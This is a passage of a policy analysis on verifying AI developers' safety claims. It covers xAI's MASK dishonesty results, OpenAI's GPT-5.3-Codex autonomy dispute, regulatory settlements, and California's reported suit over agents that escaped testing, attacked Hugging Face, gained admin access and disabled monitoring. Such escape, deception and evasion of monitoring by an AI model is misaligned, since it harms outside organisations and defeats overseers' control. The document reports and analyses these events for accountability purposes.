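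A review of this kind gives credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it. xAI was to share evaluation results under its framework, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Such a review can also miss precautions that a company takes but doesn't publish. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that they checked whether a process was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore earn credit for a capability threshold that is clear but far too high.

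The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counts other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both ratings could be accurate, because a company can write firm commitments but do little other safety work.

### Promised behaviour without a matching test

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish model specifications, long documents on how their models should behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (2026), Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examines what evidence the public has that models follow these specifications.

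Some promised behaviours have no clearly matching evaluation. OpenAI wants its models to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which includes pausing for clarification or approval when appropriate. The system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses isolated test environments and avoiding actions that destroy data. Chan found no clear evaluation of the wider promise, including whether the model paused when it should have. A customer could read both the promise and the system card and still not know how often the model exceeds its instructions.

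A developer could close this gap with a table that has one row for each promised behaviour. Chan proposes that system cards give, for each behaviour, either a test result or the reason there is none. *SpecEval* has shown that outsiders can test a specification statement by statement, though its grading was weak. Developers would also publish results from real use and keep a public list of serious violations, so readers could tell an isolated incident from a pattern.

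Chan distinguishes this behavioural evidence from process evidence, which concerns what the developer does to make its model comply. For example, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. The framework that xAI published the following month contained no measures to prevent such changes. An outsider could notice that omission without running any tests.

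Requiring developers to publish a score for every promise could also make specifications worse, because developers may prefer vague promises or drop those their models are likely to break. The scores may also be hard to interpret. Chan doubts that a figure of 95% adherence, or a difference between 95% and 98%, would always mean much, because some behaviours are harder to instil than others. A specification is also unlikely to mention behaviour that a developer wants to hide, such as a secret loyalty built into the model, so even perfect adherence wouldn't rule out such behaviour.

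### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's 2025 limits, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK and fewer than 1 answer per 20 restricted questions, avoided much of this vagueness. In the June 2026 framework that dropped them, xAI promises to release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", with a margin of safety whose size it doesn't give. An auditor could check that somebody made this determination, but has no published figure against which to check the result.

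xAI had made a similar change before the limits were dropped. According to Stelling and colleagues, its final framework, published in August 2025, left out specific capability thresholds that had been in an earlier draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity.

While the MASK limit was in force, xAI published these results.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test conditions |
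|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | System prompt with an instruction to be honest |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | November 2025 | 49% | System prompt used in the public service |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 2025 | 46% | System prompt used in the public service |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified version" of MASK |

All four results are below the limit. Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model whose result xAI set aside, had a rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

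#### What a pass on MASK shows

The rate for Grok 4.1 is so close to the limit that chance could explain why it fell below. MASK has 1,000 questions, and a model that would lie on half of all similar questions would score 49% or lower in about 27% of tests of that size. Grok 4.1 met the limit as written, but its result is weak evidence that the model lies less than half the time under this kind of pressure.

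The scoring rule also makes the rate look lower than some readers would expect. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the rate is the share of all questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it. Answers to questions on which it has no consistent belief can't count as lies. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 600 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts 450 of them. Its dishonesty rate is 45%, which passes, although it lied on 75% of the questions where the test could detect a lie.

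A model's instructions also affect its results. xAI reported that telling Grok 4 to be honest sharply reduced deception, but gave no rate without the instruction. The rate it did report was 7 percentage points below the limit. In tests of other models, *The MASK Benchmark* found that a similar instruction improved honesty by about 12%. The result for Grok 4 may therefore not apply when a business customer replaces xAI's instructions with its own.

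The fall to 27% is hard to interpret because the test changed. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) doesn't describe how xAI modified MASK. It compares the new rate with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as in the original card, and doesn't mention whether xAI tested Grok 4 again on the modified questions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the questions instead of the model. Grok 4.20 also has a mode in which several agents work together. xAI gave no MASK result for this mode because the test interferes with the agents' instructions, but the limit had no exception for such a mode.

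xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has since changed the test's name. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on "MASK-Rectified", and so does SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 card on 12 August 2026 and corrected its MASK result five days later. A limit that refers only to "MASK" doesn't settle which version of the questions applies, or whether a developer may change them.

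#### The limit on restricted questions

The closest published figures for the other limit are in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). They are for the input filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests before the model answers.

| Restricted requests | Missed by the filter | Missed when the request included an attack on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

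The filter alone was enough to meet the 5% limit for direct requests in this test, since the model can't answer more requests than the filter lets through. To meet it for biology requests with an attack, the model would also have had to refuse more than three quarters of those that got past the filter. The table gives no answer rate for the filter and model together, and it's unclear from the framework whether the limit covered attacks.

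In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI gave no figure for restricted questions and wrote only that its filter "refuses almost all direct requests". The limit of 1 in 20 was still in force when xAI published the card in April 2026, but outsiders couldn't check from the card whether the model met it.

### Consistent reports and true ones

Comparing documents can also reveal errors and unexplained changes. In the Grok 4.20 model card, xAI wrote that the model did worse than people on a test of genetic cloning problems, but the card's table gives the model 67% and people 60%. xAI apparently reused the sentence from the Grok 4.1 card, where it was correct because that model scored 46%. The error made Grok 4.20 look less capable in biology than its results implied.

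A larger discrepancy appears only when a reader compares several cards. On AgentDojo, a public test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, 5% against the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, and 33% against Grok 4.20. xAI reported the last figure without the earlier ones and concluded that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than its predecessors. The cards don't contain enough detail to tell whether the model became easier to hijack or xAI changed the test's settings.

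Some false statements cannot be detected from the documents alone. In the Grok 4 card, xAI described a test of thousands of harmful requests in six languages and reported that the model answered 0% of them, to two decimal places. A reviewer with a checklist would have given the company credit for stating the languages, grader type and scoring method. Three months later, xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal results covered only the English requests because of a mistake in the settings. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% or 7% of the requests, depending on the version. The original description was clear and consistent, so an outsider would have needed the test records or a new run to discover the error.

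## Enforcement cases and the proof each one demanded

A consumer protection authority can demand the test records that readers of a system card never see, and it can act against a company that has no such records. Texas and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have reached settlements over advertised accuracy figures for AI products. Two other cases, both unresolved, concern safety promises by OpenAI.

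### Pieces Technologies: a rate without a definition

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes for hospital staff. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate", with limits of 0.001% and 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe". *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes the settlement agreement, which describes a hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading". This description would cover both a misspelled street name and an invented drug allergy.

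Pieces had plenty of output to test. It had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the declared rate, those summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated after at least four major hospitals in the state had used the product. The agreement calls the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleges that they "may have violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In a press release, Paxton's office went further and said it had found that Pieces made deceptive claims. But Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, mentions no error rate measured by the state. A hospital couldn't tell from that summary whether the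 state suspected a true rate of 2 per 100,000 or 2,000 per 100,000.

Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement terms include the company's denial, and the case ended without a court ruling on whether the figure was true.

Pieces paid nothing, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Instead, the company accepted duties that last five years, though Pieces says Texas can rescind the agreement on request after one year.

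The central duty applies whenever Pieces uses a metric in its marketing. The company must either disclose "the meaning or definition" of the metric and "the method, procedure, or any other process" used to calculate it, as Orrick quotes the agreement, or retain an independent auditor. Pieces must also give current and future customers documentation of the product's purpose, the type of data and model it uses, its limitations, and any harmful uses the company knows about or could reasonably discover.

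Hospitals could check a disclosure of this kind. Suppose Pieces disclosed that doctors had reviewed 20,000 summaries and found no severe hallucinations, with "severe" meaning an error likely to change a patient's treatment. A hospital could work out that this review only supports a claim that the true rate is below about 15 per 100,000. It could also ask whether errors that delay treatment should count as severe.

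An auditor can examine confidential patient records, which a public description of the method can't include. But if the company publishes only the auditor's approval, customers have to trust both the auditor's definition of "severe" and its arithmetic.

### Workado and the duty of substantiation

Workado sold a program meant to tell whether a person or an AI model had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an official analysis of the settlement, describes the claim as covering all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Workado also claimed to have developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

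The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing text. An FTC official concluded that the product "did no better than a coin toss", and independent testers measured 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

The 53% figure needs a definition because the Federal Trade Commission describes it in two ways. In its press release, the figure is accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the official analysis it is accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. These measurements can differ widely. A detector that recognised 53% of AI-written texts and 98% of human-written ones would be right 75.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

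The mix of test texts also affects the advertised figure. A detector that recognised only 53% of AI-written texts but every human-written one could score 98% overall if only about 4% of the test texts came from AI. It would still miss nearly half of the texts customers bought it to find. Either reading of the 53% contradicts Workado's broad claim, but only one supports comparing the detector to a coin toss.

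Workado settled instead of contesting the complaint before a judge, so the case produced no ruling on the quality of the independent test or on how the company had arrived at 98%.

#### What the company has to hold

In its complaint, the FTC alleged either that the 98% claim was false or misleading or that Workado lacked substantiation when it made the claim. The second ground matters most where no agreed test exists.

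An authority needs evidence of a product's true accuracy to prove that an accuracy claim is false, and the company can then attack the authority's choice of texts, their length or the AI programs that produced them. The authority can instead try to prove that the claim lacks substantiation, starting with the company's own evidence and asking whether it supports the words in the advertisement. The company then has to define the claim, find a suitable test and keep the results. If the company contests the case, the authority still has to show that this evidence was missing or inadequate.

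A company must have the evidence when it makes the claim, and a favourable test afterwards doesn't make up for not having it. The FTC's order requires "competent and reliable evidence" that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", but doesn't prescribe a particular test. Workado could test 10,000 academic essays and have enough texts, but they would be the wrong kind for a claim about marketing copy. A good test on marketing copy might become outdated if customers started submitting text from newer AI models. Borderline evidence is open to argument under this standard, but a company with no relevant evidence clearly fails it.

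#### What the FTC ordered

The Federal Trade Commission approved the final order by 3 votes to 0 after receiving two public comments. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors only if the claims are not misleading and it has the required evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports.

According to the official analysis of the proposed order, Workado must also post a statement on the product's web pages describing the evidence behind a claim, no later than one day after making it. This would give customers much of what Texas required from Pieces. The FTC order also requires the evidence to be good enough to support the claim.

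Neither of the FTC's announcements mentions a fine for the original 98% claim. Each violation of the final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, and the order runs for 20 years, with some exceptions. Workado's financial risk therefore comes mainly from its future claims.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "long-range autonomy"

OpenAI's case began with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in which the company promised safeguards against misalignment when it uses models with "High" cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do.

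GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the condition more explicit.

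OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The company therefore made a safeguard depend on a property it could not measure directly.

#### The allegation and OpenAI's denial

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The group argued that the model's High rating should have triggered the misalignment safeguards before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also argued that OpenAI couldn't definitively prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for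 completing tasks independently.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Its spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations. Internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

The dispute has two parts, and only one needs a measurement. The other is whether the framework requires the safeguards for every model rated High, which a court could decide by reading the framework as it stood at release. If it does require them, OpenAI should have had them in place whether or not the model had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the framework this way and wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

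If OpenAI's reading is correct, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. Several results in the system card bear on this, but they support different answers.

| Evidence in the system card | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex | More ability to complete long tasks |
| US government testers saw it continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours | More ability to keep working |
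| It performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex at reproducing engineers' changes to a large internal codebase | No clear change |
| It solved no challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of multi-stage cyber operations | Limits on planning and recovery |

OpenAI counted a network attack as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so the first result doesn't establish that the model could carry out the attack reliably. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's behaviour in these exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". None of the results shows whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger the safeguards, because OpenAI had not set a threshold.

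OpenAI also treated missing evidence differently in the two parts of its decision. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied the rating because it couldn't rule that level out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on the absence of evidence that the model was autonomous enough. Under its cybersecurity rule, OpenAI would have needed evidence strong enough to rule out that level of autonomy. Proxy results and expert opinion might support such a conclusion, but the public evidence doesn't show how OpenAI weighed them.

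As partial protection, OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, and it saw signs of a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring happened after the event, and OpenAI conceded that this would not meet its own standard for protection against internal deployment risks. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical newsletter article from July 2026, contrasts the card's introductory statement that OpenAI was activating the "associated safeguards" with its later explanation of the missing ones. The introduction was accurate about the safeguards against misuse by customers, but a reader could easily have assumed that it covered misalignment too.

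California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan reported the allegation. Penalties under the law could reach millions of dollars. Neither the Midas Project's claim nor OpenAI's denial was an official finding.

#### How critics used the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

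The incident is strong evidence about those later models. They reportedly operated independently for days, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own reading of its framework, that combination would require the misalignment safeguards. People could still dispute whether autonomy is a property of a single model or of a large group of agents that share work, because the autonomy condition had no published threshold.

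The incident is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a newer model's success in July doesn't establish what an older one could do in February. It does show how serious the consequences could be if a company wrongly concludes that a model lacks a capability, and why a company might apply the safeguards before it has a reliable test.

Critics also argued that the attack met the framework's higher "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this but could be disputed. The threshold refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in this attack covered that range. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review.

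### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack and OpenAI's wider handling of dangerous models. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court. All its allegations are still untested.

#### The promises in dispute

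The complaint concerns safety assurances rather than an advertised error rate. According to the attorney general, OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and secure research environments that would stop its models from causing damage outside them. It also assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these statements misleading.

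The proof each statement requires depends on its wording. "Constant oversight" is close to an absolute promise, so one clear period without oversight could contradict it. Testing "appropriate safeguards" means judging which risks OpenAI knew of and which precautions were reasonable at the time. A reasonable safeguard can still fail, so the breach alone wouldn't prove that the safeguards were inappropriate.

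#### The evidence that California alleges

The state describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. Bonta's office also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If the records confirm those signs, they would be much stronger evidence that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" than the attack itself.

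The complaint alleges similar attacks on other targets, including databases of widely used code and a foreign government's health databases. It also alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access. According to the state, OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The 80 incidents don't give a failure rate without the total number of tests. If OpenAI had run 800 comparable tests, it would have lost control in 1 out of 10, but if it had run 80,000, the rate would be 1 in 1,000. The incidents could also vary widely in seriousness, depending on what counts as losing control. The state could show that oversight had lapsed without knowing the total number of tests, because a promise of constant oversight contains no error rate. But it would need to know whether each incident involved such a lapse.

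OpenAI could have learned from incidents before July that its test environment was weak. Later incidents couldn't have made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, but they could support the claim that a danger continues and that a court should order changes.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes a more recent example from the state's case. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is directly relevant to the assurance of robust monitoring, but the state would still have to connect it to what OpenAI had promised and when.

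In its complaint, the state objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models. This is normal testing practice, because evaluators often need models without safeguards to measure ability. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI tested such models in an environment it had reason to think they could escape from.

#### Legal grounds and the place of SB 53

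The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a state provision on public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms or endangers the public. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on a false statement, so California could in principle lose its argument about OpenAI's assurances and still win on the danger from the company's testing.

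The caption does not cite SB 53. Reports by the Associated Press and in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* don't mention it either, and describe the case in terms of public nuisance, misleading assurances or unfair competition. SB 53 could still be part of the dispute, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to the Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the suit is not, on its face, the first direct enforcement of SB 53 that the group had sought.

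#### OpenAI's answer and the current position

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards, its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. The company said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

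This answer may help OpenAI argue that the problem is difficult and that it has responded responsibly. It doesn't address whether the earlier assurances about monitoring and isolation were accurate. Other companies may have similar problems without having made the same promises.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. Pusateri describes the company's effort since the attack as "extensive and transparent". A court can resolve some of this by deciding which records OpenAI has to produce.

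California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up its profits from those practices. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that Attorney General Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter, but reports no ruling or other court action.

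### What a challenger can ask for without an agreed test

In each case, someone challenged a company's claim about a property without first having a standard test for it. The challenger could ask for evidence the company could supply more easily than the challenger could.

| Case | Evidence the company can supply | Agreed test that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | The definition and calculation behind its rate | A standard count of severe hallucinations in medical summaries |
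| Workado | Results it held when it advertised 98% accuracy | A standard accuracy test for every kind of text |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The framework's wording at release and the basis for judging autonomy absent | A measure of long-range autonomy with a threshold |
| California's suit | Records of monitoring, earlier escapes and responses to them | A measure of how securely a laboratory contains its agents |

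This approach is most effective when a company has made a specific claim. Workado had claimed "98 percent," so the FTC could compare the company's evidence with a definite figure. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards gives a company more room to defend its choices. Companies could respond by making vaguer claims, as xAI did when it replaced its numerical limits with a promise that risks would be acceptable.

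The duty to substantiate claims could still expose some of that vagueness. If the FTC's standard applied to OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex did not demonstrate long-range autonomy, the company would have to produce its proxy results and explain why they supported the statement. It could use imperfect measures, but it couldn't treat the lack of a perfect one as evidence. No authority has applied the standard to that statement, and a promise in a safety framework may raise different legal questions from an advertisement.

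The settlements offer limited guidance on how much evidence is enough. Both companies accepted terms before a judge had examined the claims, and both authorities focused on future statements. A developer could learn from the settlements that it should define its metrics and keep its test records, but not whether 3,000 graded outputs would be enough to support a particular claim.

A finding that a declared figure lacks support also doesn't establish the true figure. After the settlement, a Texas hospital had a better right to ask how Pieces calculated its hallucination rate, but it still didn't know how many of the summaries used on its wards contained a serious error.

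## Whether agreed tests must come before enforcement

Pieces and Workado published their accuracy figures voluntarily, and either company could have avoided trouble by publishing none. Some newer laws remove that option by requiring companies to declare figures, publish safety plans or submit to audits, although nobody has settled how to measure many of the properties involved.

### Duties without an agreed method

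Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must design the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The European Commission's role under the same article is only to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

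Suppose a provider declares that its screening tool is 92% accurate, and 8 of every 100 applicants are suitable for the job. A tool that rejected everybody would also be 92% accurate. An auditor could confirm the figure from the provider's records and object that it is a poor metric. But without an agreed method, the auditor couldn't point to a rule requiring the provider to report how many suitable applicants the tool finds.

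The EU intends harmonised standards to fill this gap. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The standards bodies fell behind schedule. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws.

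California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it contains. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore can't use those reports to check a developer's claims.

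An auditor could compare a developer's records with its framework, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to address opposition.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits, starting in 2028. How much an audit can establish depends on what the developer has promised. For instance, an auditor can check whether a developer kept to a fixed schedule of tests, but can hardly check a promise like xAI's that risks will be "acceptable".

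### The case for settling the tests first

A company should be able to tell in advance whether its conduct will lead to a penalty, which is hard when competent testers disagree. If a law had required a score of at least 80 on the reading test that the UK and US institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B, the model would have complied according to the US result but not the UK one. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed far more, so a legal limit on autonomy would be even harder to defend in court.

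Early laws can also make weak tests permanent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and others on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. METR's January 2026 task suite was nearly saturated soon after its release, so a legislature that had written it into law would have needed to amend the law within months.

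Evaluation researchers have doubts about the available tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that moving from one model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. If she is right, an official pass could give the public more confidence than the test deserves.

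These arguments are strong reasons not to fine a company for exceeding a number that testers can't measure consistently, but weaker reasons to postpone every duty. A provider already knows which metric it used to test its screening tool and could disclose it now, but the EU postponed the duty to disclose it together with the duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee that anyone will produce a test. Developing one takes money and access to models, and a developer whose model might fail has little reason to hurry. A legal deadline gives the industry a reason to settle on a method, although the method can be rushed as a result.

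### The case for enforcing disclosure and honesty now

John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Under this approach, governments punish false or unsupported statements and leave the choice of test open. A company's own records can often show whether it ran a test, switched on a safeguard or knew of an earlier escape. The enforcement cases over Pieces, Workado and OpenAI rely heavily on such factual questions.

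Disclosure can also help develop the tests. If ten developers publish their prompts, settings and failures, other researchers can learn which methods work. According to the Carnegie report, this is the main purpose of SB 53. Developers, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the developers' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state before SB 53, called this approach "trust but verify".

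SB 53 was also a political compromise. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) contrasts it with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics had objected that SB 1047 created new liability and required developers to include a shutdown mechanism in their models. SB 53 instead lets companies fill in many of the requirements as they establish best practices.

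SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. If a developer reports that its biology tests found no meaningful uplift, the attorney general can compare that statement with the rest of the filing, but may have no reason to demand the raw results unless an employee complains or something goes wrong. The law's good-faith exception could also protect a developer that sincerely relied on a poor test.

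Enforcing honesty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A regulator could limit this by requiring each framework to name, for every threshold, the test, the conditions and the result that would count as crossing it. The developer would still choose these, so the state wouldn't have to pick a test, but the developer could no longer leave a word like "meaningful" undefined. Texas obtained something similar from Pieces, though only for metrics the company chooses to advertise.

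### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments should license private regulators. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, has promoted a similar plan for what it calls independent verification organisations. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how the scheme would work, although he opposes it:

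1. The government sets outcome standards, which describe the results it wants without prescribing a test.
2. It licenses several verifiers.
3. Developers can choose to have a licensed verifier certify them, and in return get some protection from liability.
4. A verifier can lose its licence if it fails to secure the required outcomes.

In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier can also impose meaningful penalties on a developer without having to drop it as a client.

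Licensing verifiers is attractive because a legislature can often agree on what outcome it wants before anyone knows how best to measure it. An outcome standard might be that no agent under test reaches a computer outside the test environment. One verifier could monitor network traffic, while another could hire hackers to look for ways out. If the hackers found more weaknesses, other verifiers could copy the method without waiting for a new law. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that evaluation has to be continuous, because a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update. Licensed verifiers could adapt to such changes faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

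Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also hopes that verifiers would "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that vaccines have become a political issue even though they are safe.

The scheme has its own measurement problem, because the worst outcomes are rare. If the standard allowed one catastrophe per century among a verifier's clients, the government would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, by the rule of three, to confirm that the verifier had met it. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by more frequent events, such as escapes from test environments, and somebody would have to show that these events predict catastrophes.

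#### What California enacted

Newsom signed a much weaker version of the scheme, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. In an early version of the bill, certification was a defence to claims for injury or property damage (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A later version only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to rebut that presumption. In the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim, and no developer has to hire a verifier.

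The final law also dropped the outcome standards. Under an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have published minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, a would-be verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state's Government Operations Agency considers the verifier's expertise and independence. The state therefore approves the verifier without approving a test or setting a result the verifier must ensure.

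A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state AI laws. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, audit reports must cover their limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. These audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without measuring a model's behaviour.

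The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027.

### Scholl's objection

Scholl expects verifiers to apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost. He mainly compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten their survival, while being strict lost them business immediately.

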